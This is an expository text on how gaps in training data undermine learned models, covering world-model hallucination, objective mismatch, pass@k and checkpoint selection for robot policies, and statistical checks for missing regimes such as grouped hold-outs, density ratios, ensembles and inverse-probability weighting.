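The model needs the internal state $z_t$ because a camera doesn't show everything. If $z_t$ no longer represents an obstacle hidden behind a box, the model may predict a clear path.

A policy trained in a world model may keep the model's mistakes after it stops using the model. Developers can also use a world model to test policies, but the test is informative only if the model covers the conditions in which the policy will work. The most direct use is planning, in which a program uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

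### Why a planner finds a model's errors

A learner that picks the highest of several estimates tends to pick an overestimate, as in the example with six actions. A planner has the same weakness, and the problem gets worse as it considers more plans. Suppose a robot's world model correctly predicts that familiar ways of picking up a cup earn 5 points. Unfamiliar ways earn 3, but the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. If the planner considers one unfamiliar plan, there is about a 25% chance that the plan's predicted value exceeds 5. With ten unfamiliar plans, the planner has about a 95% chance of choosing one of them and getting 3 points instead of 5.

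### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, described a more general problem. Training a world model and controlling a robot with it are two separate optimisations:

$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i).$$

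Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states $s_i'$ under the model, while the controller searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward $r$. Because the training objective doesn't include the reward, it penalizes an error that makes the robot fall over no more than an equally large error that changes nothing.

Engineers traditionally choose test movements that cover a machine's whole range before they fit a model of it. A learning robot usually collects data while it pursues a goal, so most of its data comes from situations it encounters on the way to that goal.

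Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated two-legged runner. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert control, but the two had no clear relation on data spread over the whole range of states. They also tested the cart's controller throughout training. For the better types of model, reward peaked and then fell while the validation loss was still slowly improving.

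Another experiment started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to the model that would lower the reward without lowering the validation likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, reduced the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment.

They built this model to fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models, but the problem can arise even when no regime is missing from the validation data. Here the validation data came from the controller's own runs, and the average loss gave too little weight to the few predictions that mattered.

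One remedy is to weight states near an expert's path more heavily in training. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing a good path beforehand. Models trained only on states very close to the path also controlled the cart worse, because they were less reliable when the cart strayed. Behaviour cloning has a similar weakness.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Recent world models generate video that responds to actions. In a rollout, the model repeatedly predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the video can look convincing long after it has stopped matching what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call this hallucination and argue that it is mainly a problem of data coverage.

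The dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking machines and arcade games. The first round of training left out ten of the tasks. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. It has three parts, each of which can fail in a different way: an encoder that compresses each image into a code, a dynamics network that predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image.

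- In *perceptual hallucination*, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Shown an unfamiliar maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect this, the researchers shuffle the actions among examples and check whether the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
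- In *scene-diverging hallucination*, a rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The average image error would hardly reveal the second kind if most recorded actions were alike. A model that ignored the controls could still predict what usually happens next, but it would be useless to a planner because every plan would seem to have the same result.

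### How strong is the link to coverage?

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs that need no labels or extra training. The first is how much a predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction keeps changing as the network refines it step by step. The third is how much predictions vary when they start from different random noise, similar to how other researchers compare separately trained models. They divide all three by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them even when the model is working well.

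Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each warning sign had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality. The signs can therefore predict errors within the 200 training tasks, but the correlation doesn't yet show that thin data caused those errors.

For four tasks, the researchers mapped how often each position appeared in the training data and where the re-encoding error was high. High errors were concentrated in rarely visited areas, especially around the edges. But re-encoding error is only a warning sign of rollout error, which the maps do not show.

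A more direct comparison uses the AUC, the same measure as in the chemistry experiments, on which guessing scores 0.5. The task is to identify "divergent" rollouts, meaning those that are no closer to the truth than a frozen copy of the last real image.

| Signal | AUC for divergent rollouts | AUC for ignored actions |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.919 | 0.887 |
| Unsettled prediction | 0.939 | 0.868 |
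| Spread between random starts | 0.934 | 0.873 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.927 | 0.803 |
| Distance from nearest neighbours in the data | 0.731 | 0.814 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.534 | 0.596 |

The last two signals are the closest to a direct measure of coverage, and both did worse than the model's own warning signs. The frame count is crude, since a few minutes of video may cover a swinging pendulum better than hours cover a varied game. Motion alone identified divergent rollouts about as well as the warning signs did. When little moves, it is hard to predict better than a frozen image does, so the warning signs may have worked partly because they were divided by motion.

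The ten held-out tasks give better evidence for the coverage explanation. Hansen and Wang measure image quality in decibels (dB), where 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error. On ten familiar tasks, the encoder and decoder reproduced images at 37.7 dB, and rollouts were 3.0 dB better than a frozen image. On the ten new tasks, they reproduced images at only 17.4 dB, and rollouts were 12.4 dB worse than a frozen image. The best of several publicly available encoders, trained on far more varied video, did equally well on both sets, so the new images were not inherently harder. After training on 50 recorded episodes per new task, Hansen and Wang's own model reproduced the new images at about 35 dB or better.

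### Rebalancing old data and collecting new data

In the original archive, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely to be sampled. This improved rollouts on the familiar tasks by an average of 0.88 dB, which is about 18% less squared error, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. When two versions differed only in how the researchers sampled data for the dynamics network, equal sampling accounted for a gain of 0.46 dB and made the predictions respond more to the actions.

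On the ten new tasks, the rebalanced model was no better at reproducing images or generating rollouts. As with the courier's log, reweighting the data can't help with cases that are missing from the archive.

To fill those gaps, Hansen and Wang used the planner's weakness. Their program simulates several sequences of actions, picks the one with the largest predicted hallucination, and carries it out in the real environment. The recording then shows what happens where the model is predicted to fail. They compared this "curiosity" method with other ways of collecting 50 episodes per task. The table gives results on the new tasks, with the planner's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

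| New data | Rollout compared with a frozen image | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The planner scored about 90% as high with data gathered through curiosity, which required no expert, as it did with expert or human data. These scores are rough because they come from only three episodes per task. On the rollout measure, curiosity did only slightly better than random actions.

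Adding episodes in which the agent did nothing improved rollouts by 13 dB, yet the planner did worse than with no new data. This looks like objective mismatch. Another possible cause is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, and that policy could have learned to do nothing.

The ranking also depended on who had recorded the test data. On expert recordings, curiosity-driven data gave slightly better rollouts than expert data and clearly better ones than data from random actions. On recordings of human play, human data did best by far, and random actions did better than curiosity. Hansen and Wang observe that the policy whose data was most like the test set did best. All the experiments used simulated tasks and a fairly small model, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real cameras or much larger networks.

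### One attempt and many attempts

The recordings a robot contributes also depend on when its training stops. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied policies that first learn from human demonstrations and then improve with further training, often on their own runs. Most were diffusion policies, which turn random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements. Because the numbers differ each time, a policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting position.

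They use a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts from the same start succeeds, averaged over starts. If $q(c)$ is the chance that a single attempt from start $c$ succeeds, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_c\left[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\right].$$

This is the ordinary success rate when $k=1$, and when $k$ is large it is close to the *policy coverage*, the share of starts from which the policy can succeed at all.

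Suppose half the starts are easy and half are hard, and we compare two *checkpoints* (copies of the policy saved at different points in training).

| | Success from easy starts | Success from hard starts | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 60% | 20% | 40% | 95% |
| Later checkpoint | 90% | 2% | 46% | 59% |

The later checkpoint has the better average, but it has almost lost the ability to succeed from hard starts. When $k = 10$, a small increase in $q$ raises pass@k by $10(1-q)^9$ times as much. That factor is 512 times larger at $q = 0.2$ than at $q = 0.6$, so gains on easy starts do little to offset losses on hard ones.

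Sun and colleagues found this pattern in several simulated tasks. In a threading task, they ran each checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starts. Late in training, the share of starts with no successes and the share with many successes both rose. In an assembly task, pass@1 rose from 0.299 to 0.328 between two checkpoints while pass@10 fell from 0.639 to 0.591. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger $k$.

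### What two checkpoints record

If we run the two invented checkpoints once from each of 100 easy and 100 hard starts, the earlier one succeeds 80 times, including 20 from hard starts. The later one succeeds 92 times, but only 2 of those are from hard starts. Training a policy on the later checkpoint's successes would therefore provide more recordings but very few from hard starts, where the policy most needs to improve.

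Sun and colleagues ran this experiment with two checkpoints from the same training run, an earlier one and the final one, chosen to have similar ordinary success rates. They collected the same number of runs from each checkpoint and kept the successful ones. They then added each checkpoint's successes separately to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on each of the two resulting datasets.

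| Task | Source of the added runs | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Earlier checkpoint | 0.371 | 0.886 |
| Threading | Final checkpoint | 0.321 | 0.812 |
| Mug cleanup | Earlier checkpoint | 0.558 | 0.914 |
| Mug cleanup | Final checkpoint | 0.502 | 0.866 |

The earlier checkpoint's recordings led to a better new policy in both tasks, even when that policy had only one attempt. The figures have no error bars, so we can't tell how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

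The researchers then trained world models on 200 demonstrations and 1,000 runs from either the earlier or the later checkpoint, this time including failures. They tested the models on runs from many different checkpoints. The models trained on the earlier checkpoint's runs had slightly lower errors at every number of steps ahead that they tested. Two steps ahead, the errors were 0.1033 versus 0.1059 for threading (about 2.5% lower) and 0.1275 versus 0.1291 for mug cleanup (about 1.2% lower).

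A test with a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block showed a larger effect. World models trained with 200 runs from the earlier checkpoint predicted images 1.1 dB better than those trained with runs from the final one, or about 22% less squared error. The earlier checkpoint also succeeded at the pushing task more often, although the researchers compared the two checkpoints from only 20 starts.

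Better recordings explain only part of the earlier checkpoints' advantage. In one experiment, an earlier and a later checkpoint were trained further on identical human demonstrations, and the earlier one still did better. The earlier checkpoint may be easier to adapt. Sun and colleagues also warn against choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@k for a large $k$. A much earlier checkpoint with a lower success rate sometimes did better after a long period of reinforcement learning, but could do worse after a shorter one.

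### Errors that the average hides

Measuring pass@k on a real robot would take a lot of work, because someone would have to restore the same starting conditions for each attempt. Sun and colleagues therefore choose checkpoints using only held-out demonstrations. For each recorded image, the policy proposes many movements, and the program measures how far each one is from what the human did and sorts these errors from smallest to largest.

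The small errors show whether the policy still sometimes proposes a movement close to the human's, and the large ones show how bad its poorer proposals are. Early in training, the proposals are widely scattered, but a few are very good. Later, they cluster, so the worst improve while the best move further from the human's choice.

The program rescales the error at each position in the ranking so that the best checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It averages the lower half of the ranking into one score and the upper half into another, then picks the checkpoint whose worse score is lowest. Suppose an early checkpoint has scores of 0.1 and 0.9, a middle one 0.3 and 0.4, and a late one 0.8 and 0. The program picks the middle one, because its worse score is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the early one and 0.8 for the late one.

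In the threading task, this method picked the same checkpoint as a similar calculation based on actual pass@k results, and in other settings it picked a nearby one. Using only the best proposal tended to pick a checkpoint that was too early, because a robot needs acceptable movements throughout a run, not just an occasional excellent one.

So the held-out recordings contained useful information about coverage that averaging the errors removed. Similarly, the image classifiers had equal scores but disagreed on many photographs.

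### Policy coverage and data coverage

In these experiments, policy coverage fell during training even though the demonstrations stayed the same. Overfitting seems to be the main cause. Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their proposals for new images. The proposals became more alike at first, but later diverged as each policy fitted its own examples more closely. Coverage also fell with networks of very different sizes and with several learning-rate schedules.

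However, scarce data makes the loss of coverage worse. Late in training, the network's held-out error generally rose more in situations with few similar demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations instead of 200, policy coverage usually declined less and sometimes later. A policy that has lost coverage adds few successful recordings from hard starts, so the next archive may also have little data from them.

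Generating additional examples can slow this process. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to produce matching images and movements, stopped its training before it copied the demonstrations too closely, and used its output for half of the policy's training data. In one assembly task, this raised pass@10 from below 0.1 to about 0.8. The generator learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, so the gain probably comes from reducing overfitting rather than from covering situations missing from the demonstrations.

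Pass@k can also miss gaps, because it covers only the starting conditions included in the test. If every test takes place in bright light, a policy can have a pass@32 of 100% and still fail whenever the room is dark.

### The same problem in language models

Chen and colleagues, in *The Coverage Principle*, define a similar property for language models that produce $N$ answers and keep the best. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ in the training data's distribution, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the model. Their measure is

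$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $x$ is a random question and $y$ an answer drawn from the data's distribution. It is the share of answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the data do, so a *low* value means good coverage. The ratio resembles the density ratio for an archive, but the model's probabilities are now in the denominator. When the data's answers are good, "coverage" here therefore means having enough probability on good answers to produce one within about $N$ attempts.

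Suppose every question has one correct answer, which the data always give. Model A assigns the correct answer a probability of 10% on every question. Model B assigns it 90% on four out of five questions and 0.1% on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 2.30 | 1.47 |
| Success with one answer | 10% | 72% |
| $\text{Cov}_{50}$ | 0% | 20% |
| Success with 50 answers | 99% | 81% |

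Model B has the lower average loss and does much better with one attempt, but worse with 50. The average loss is the mean of the log ratio, whereas $\text{Cov}_N$ measures only how often the ratio is very large. A low average loss guarantees some coverage, because $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most the average log ratio divided by $\log(N/e)$. But the loss adds up over the words of an answer, so the guarantee can become useless for long answers. In a graph problem, the total loss grew with length while the coverage measure hardly changed.

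Chen and colleagues prove that training to predict the next word can achieve good coverage faster than this guarantee suggests. But the result concerns how well the model reproduces the data. If the data give a correct answer only 10% of the time, the bound on the final error is ten times larger than if they always gave one.

A language model can write 50 answers and keep only the best, provided there is a way to identify it, but a robot that drops a glass on its first attempt can't try again from the same start.

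### An endoscope that lunged forward

Physical tests can expose failures that careful offline work misses. In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent developed policies to steer a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, into an opening and advance through it. People authorised each physical test. The agent began without recordings of this task, but it had 100 episodes of an endoscope following a target and 100 of another endoscope moving through a model of a colon.

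Held-out episodes helped the agent choose between designs, leading it to switch to a different way of representing movements that reduced the error on both kinds of recording. But a program that ignored the image and repeated the human's previous action had an even lower error, much like the driving model without vision. This program received the correct previous action at every step, so it could not have controlled the endoscope by itself.

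The agent then combined the two skills into a simple policy that steered the endoscope towards the opening and moved it forward after four predictions in a row that needed little bending. On the old recordings, the forward command appeared more often when the target was well aligned, as intended. On the physical endoscope, the policy failed all 16 attempts, and an operator had to press the emergency stop every time. The tube typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds. The old recordings contained no examples of such an abrupt switch between the two skills, and the policy had not learned to stop on contact.

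The next design used a pretrained vision-language model and succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts. Three rounds of revision raised this to 8, then 14, then 17. From the second revision onwards, the agent also used failed runs, changing the training target to "don't advance" for moments shortly before a failure and moments when the tube moved forward while sharply bent. A separate series of policies that learned only from its own successes ended at 3 out of 21.

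The failed runs were probably useful, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them. Ng and colleagues point out that the two series also differed in their instructions, successful examples and control settings. The rise from 2 to 8 came before the agent used any failures. In later tests on pig tissue, the success-only policy went from 4 to 7 successes out of 21 when it was given the final policy's control settings. The final policy had 16. The settings therefore seem to explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

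The final policy also succeeded in 13 to 15 of 21 attempts in each of three new conditions: dimmer light, a rearranged test model and a different endoscope. In the later tissue tests, both an experienced operator and a novice succeeded in all 21 of their attempts.

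## Checks that can reveal a missing regime, and what each assumes

The endoscope's operators discovered what the recordings lacked only when the tube lunged forward. Developers can often get an earlier warning. The least demanding check requires only the archive, but it can't reveal every gap. Other checks require more, such as data from the place of use or decisions made at random.

### Holding out whole groups

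A random split puts similar records in both the training and test sets. For example, a chemical patent often describes the same reaction with dozens of related molecules, so a model tested on one of them has probably trained on others. In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this overlap helps a model that predicts reaction products. They trained the same kind of model on equally large sets of patented reactions and changed only how they split the data.

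| What the researchers kept together | First prediction correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 65% |
| All reactions from one document | 58% |
| All reactions from one author | 55% |

A chemist who wants to use the model on her own new reactions should expect something closer to 55%.

Which group to hold out depends on what will be new when the model is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people. If doctors will use the model on new patients, these count as 30 independent cases. Repeating a random split of the 600 recordings makes the score more stable, but it still measures performance on patients who also appear in the training data.

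With few groups, the score is also very uncertain. Suppose a developer holds out each of five hospitals in turn, and the model's accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If accuracy varies roughly normally across hospitals, a 95% range for accuracy at a sixth hospital extends about 18 points either side of the average of the five. Even this range assumes that the sixth hospital is much like the other five.

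A grouped hold-out measures how well a model handles one particular gap in its training data, and the result depends on what data remains. When Bradshaw and colleagues removed one subtype of Suzuki coupling, a common way of joining carbon atoms, accuracy on that subtype fell by less than 10%. Removing every kind of Suzuki coupling reduced accuracy far more. For Heck reactions, another family, a model trained on no examples was right 7% of the time, compared with 63% for a model trained on 1,000.

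Removing a named group from the training data doesn't necessarily remove a regime, as with strong cyclones in a single ocean. Many held-out groups are easy to predict. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 such tests on models that predict properties of crystals. In one series, they removed every material containing a given element. One neural network still explained more than 95% of the variation in the energy of formation for 85% of the elements. Most of the held-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Removing all cubic crystals, for instance, leaves crystals that are only slightly distorted from a cube.

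The archive may also contain no group that resembles the real gap. Bradshaw and colleagues trained one model on patents up to 1996, which included a single Buchwald–Hartwig reaction. It correctly predicted 5.2% of a later test set of these reactions, while models trained on more recent patents exceeded 60%. Nobody in 1996 could have measured this weakness by splitting the patents differently, because almost all the reactions needed for the test appeared only in later patents. The delivery firm has the same problem with road B on an ordinary day.

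### Comparing the archive with unlabelled data

A developer can often collect inputs from the place of use long before she knows the outcomes. Suppose the firm's vans have been driving for a month, and their logs show the road and whether A was open, but not the travel times. The firm can mix these records with an equal number from the archive and train a classifier to tell which source each record came from. If $c(x)$ is the best possible estimate of the probability that record $x$ came from the vans, then

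$$\frac{d^T(x)}{d^D(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

This is the density ratio that measures coverage. A probability of 0.5 means a ratio of 1, and 0.9 means a ratio of 9. For road B on an ordinary day, the ratio against the joint archive was about 200, which corresponds to $c = 0.995$. Against the first courier's log alone, $c$ is 1 and the ratio is infinite. The firm can therefore find this gap without timing any trips.

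With only two roads, the firm could count the trips. A classifier is more useful for images or long medical records, but there the estimated ratios can be badly wrong. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains why with two bell curves of the same width, centred at $m$ and $-m$. The true ratio at $x$ is $e^{2mx}$. If $m = 3$ and the classifier trains on 100 points from each curve, there is at least a 76% chance that the two samples don't overlap. The classifier can then separate them perfectly with an arbitrarily steep boundary, which pushes its estimated ratios towards zero on one side and infinity on the other, whereas the true ratio at $x = 0.5$ is only about 20.

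This happens more easily with many variables because small differences add up. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimates usually became unreliable when the average logarithm of the ratio exceeded about 20. Suppose each of 200 independent measurements shifts by half a standard deviation, which might look minor on its own. Each shift adds 0.125 to the average logarithm, for a total of 25. More data helps very slowly. In one of their tests, the sample had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. Their method builds a chain of intermediate data sets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours. It works much better for distant distributions, but it still requires that everything that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the archive.

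High-dimensional tests can also miss a change, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns. If only two of 200 measurements have shifted, random variation in the other 198 can hide the change.

A detected difference may also be harmless. On four data sets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), including bank marketing and hospital readmission records, every standard detector separated old data from new with an AUC of at least 0.9, but the model's loss of accuracy stayed below the study's threshold for harm of about 5 percentage points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a simulated example in which standard tests flagged a variable that the model didn't use and that didn't affect the outcome.

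So the comparison is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting how much error to expect there. It also assumes that the new sample represents later use and that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. A month of driving in June includes no snow, so it would not represent winter driving. If the city has narrowed road A, the two sets of records may look identical even though outcomes there have changed.

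### Disagreement among models trained alike

A developer can also train several copies of a model from different random starting values and compare their predictions on the new unlabelled records. The copies should agree where the archive contains plenty of data, because they all have to fit that data, but they may differ where it contains little.

This often works. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites several benchmarks in which such groups of networks, called deep ensembles, recognised unfamiliar data better than methods that approximate Bayesian inference did. Their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks' probabilities are well calibrated. But the method doesn't compare a new input with the training data, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, so it depends on the copies making different predictions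 for unfamiliar inputs.

The courier's log shows how the copies can fail to disagree. Suppose the firm fits a linear formula with one number for the minutes added by taking road B and another for the minutes added by the closure, plus a small penalty on large numbers. Trips on B during closures took 20 minutes longer than ordinary trips on A, and the penalty is smallest when each factor gets half of that difference. Every copy will therefore predict about 32 minutes for road B on an ordinary day, whether the true time is 22 or 42.

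Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a more general version of this. In his example, a hidden coin affects outcomes only in a region that nobody has sampled, so records from elsewhere contain no information about it. He trained groups of eight small networks on many such problems. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true uncertainty about the coin's effect stayed at 0.3681. Each network learned to give both outcomes an equal chance, so the networks weren't overconfident. But someone relying on their agreement might wrongly conclude that nothing more could be learned, when a few observations from the unsampled region would have revealed the coin's effect.

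Disagreement can also be too high. For linear models with more parameters than records, Young shows that the spread of predictions outside the data depends on the scale of the random starting values. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance on the same data.

The type of network matters too. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that pass information between connected points, such as neighbouring places on a road map. An ensemble of five such networks, used to predict traffic speeds, had low uncertainty everywhere, even far from the training data. A Gaussian process, a different statistical method, correctly became less certain with distance. Across all eight data sets, the networks in each ensemble made nearly the same predictions. The researchers suggest this happens because such networks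 smooth their predictions between neighbours, which leaves the ensemble's members little room to differ. That explanation may not apply to other types of network, and ensembles have done considerably better on images.

Using different kinds of model doesn't always reveal a missing regime. When Li and colleagues removed all materials containing hydrogen or fluorine from the training data, every type of model they tested, from decision trees to neural networks, overestimated the energy of those materials.

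Another approach is to look for disagreement deliberately. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method that trains models to agree on known data and disagree on a new, unlabelled sample. If they can easily do both, the archive doesn't determine the answer for that sample. The road model and the day model are such a pair. The method can work with fewer than 100 new records. However, a flexible enough model can disagree about almost anything, so the result is meaningful only when compared with how easily the models disagree on fresh data of the kind already in the archive.

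Before relying on low disagreement, a developer can hold out a known group and check that disagreement rises on that group, but the missing regime may behave differently.

### Recording how each observation arose

Checking for a missing regime takes much less guesswork if the archive records, for each decision, the options available, the version of the rule in force, the probability the rule gave each option, and the reason for any missing outcome. Before training a model, anyone can then list the options to which the rule gave zero probability.

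The probabilities also allow *inverse-probability weighting*, the principle used to correct the police records. Suppose the firm's program chooses roads at random, with probabilities that depend on traffic.

| | Days | Chance of taking road B | Trips on B | Time on B | Weight per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 min | 1.25 |
| Busy | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 min | 5 |

The recorded trips on road B average 24 minutes, but if every van had taken B, the average would have been 30. The program preferred B on quiet days, so those days are overrepresented. To correct this, the firm divides each trip's time by the probability of taking B that day:

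$$\hat{y}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = B} \frac{y_i}{\pi(B \mid s_i)} = \frac{80 \times 20/0.8 + 20 \times 40/0.2}{200} = 30.$$

Each busy-day trip counts five times because it stands for itself and four similar days on which the van took road A.

Now suppose the program never takes road B on busy days. The calculation returns $2{,}000/200 = 10$ minutes, although no trip on B took less than 20. It doesn't divide by zero, because there are no busy-day trips on B to include. Some analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead, which gives a more plausible 20 minutes, but this is only the quiet-day average. The sum of the weights can reveal the problem, because it should be close to the number of days, 200, and here it is 100.

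A very small probability causes a milder form of the same problem. If the chance of taking B on a busy day is 1%, the firm can expect one such trip, which gets a weight of 100. The estimate is 10 minutes with no such trips, 30 with one, and 50 with two. The method is right on average, but it is off by at least 20 minutes about 63% of the time. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, explain that this is hard to avoid. For a wide class of estimators, the variance has a lower limit that rises as the probability falls, and doing better requires assumptions about the outcomes.

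If nobody recorded the probabilities, an analyst has to estimate them from past decisions, which again requires ignorability, as with the loan applicants. Recording more variables makes ignorability more plausible, but it also makes each decision easier to predict, so more of the probabilities move towards 0 or 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between ignorability and the assumption that the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The loan officer who phoned applicants is an extreme case. If the form had recorded job security, the analyst would have known why she approved some applicants and not others, but the approval probabilities would have been 1 and 0, so the weights couldn't have filled the gap.

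One simple check is to train a classifier to predict which of two treatments each patient received. If every patient had at least a 10% chance of receiving each treatment, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. If one reaches 97% on a large held-out set, some patients must have had less than a 10% chance of receiving one of the treatments.

### Leaving a small share of decisions to chance

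A firm can't remove a zero from an old log, but it can keep zeros out of the next one. Suppose it sends a van down road B on a randomly chosen 2% of 1,000 ordinary days. It can expect 20 trips. If individual times have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02}} \approx 0.22\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the standard error is 2.2 minutes, small enough to easily tell 22 minutes from 42. Halving the standard error would take four times as many trips.

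Because the days are picked at random, the firm needs no assumption about what its drivers knew. The chemists' random recipes and the near-random assignment of judges were informative for the same reason. DAgger and curiosity-driven collection may reveal serious errors sooner, but a random share is better for estimating averages and can reveal errors where nobody thought to look.

The random share has to be large enough for the number of decisions. Young shows that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to the share from the missing region, and that a share much smaller than $1/n$ provides almost no information in $n$ decisions. The 20 observations are also too few to answer many questions. If the firm spreads them over ten routes, it gets two trips per route, with a standard error of $0.71\,\sigma$ for each. If snow falls on 5% of the days, the firm can expect only one random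 trip in snow, and about 37% of the time it will get none. Twenty trips without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 14%, so a small random share can measure typical results but can't establish safety.

The loss from exploration is often small compared with what it can save. If road B takes 20 minutes longer than A, the 20 trips add 400 minutes, or 0.4 minutes per delivery over the 1,000 days. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that B is 5 minutes faster and an 80% chance that it is 20 minutes slower. The experiment then adds an expected 300 minutes and saves an expected 1 minute on every later trip, so the firm can expect to recover the lost time after about 300 more trips. The firm can lose less time by stopping early if the first few trips are clearly slower.

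The same 2% would be much harder to justify if each bad result injured someone. A sensible rule is to exclude unacceptable options first, as the chemists recommended, begin where mistakes are reversible, and agree beforehand on when to stop. The log should include the excluded options and the reasons for excluding them. In medicine, researchers generally justify random assignment on the grounds that experts are uncertain which treatment is better.

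People affected by a random decision should normally know about it and be free to refuse, particularly if they bear the risk and others get most of the benefit. Asking for consent can bias the sample, because those who refuse may differ from those who agree. If only healthier patients volunteer, the archive will still lack results for the frailest. The hospital should still ask for consent, but it should record how many people refused and avoid applying the results to them without further evidence.

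Where trials are unacceptable, a developer can let the program recommend actions without carrying them out. This shows how often it would choose actions that the archived data don't cover, but not what the outcomes would be. Records from another hospital with different rules may supply those outcomes, if its patients are similar enough.

A simulator can also supply outcomes without putting anyone at risk. According to Wang and colleagues, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the simulator is independent of the system under test and covers the conditions of use. A simulator built from physical equations, as in weather forecasting, is often a better choice than one trained on the same archive, because its designers can state the conditions under which the equations hold.

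If none of this is possible, the remaining option is to restrict where the model makes decisions. A hospital can refer patients unlike those in its records to a doctor, though the doctor may also have little experience with them. The delivery firm has an easier choice because it can leave road B out of its route planner until someone has driven it on an ordinary day.
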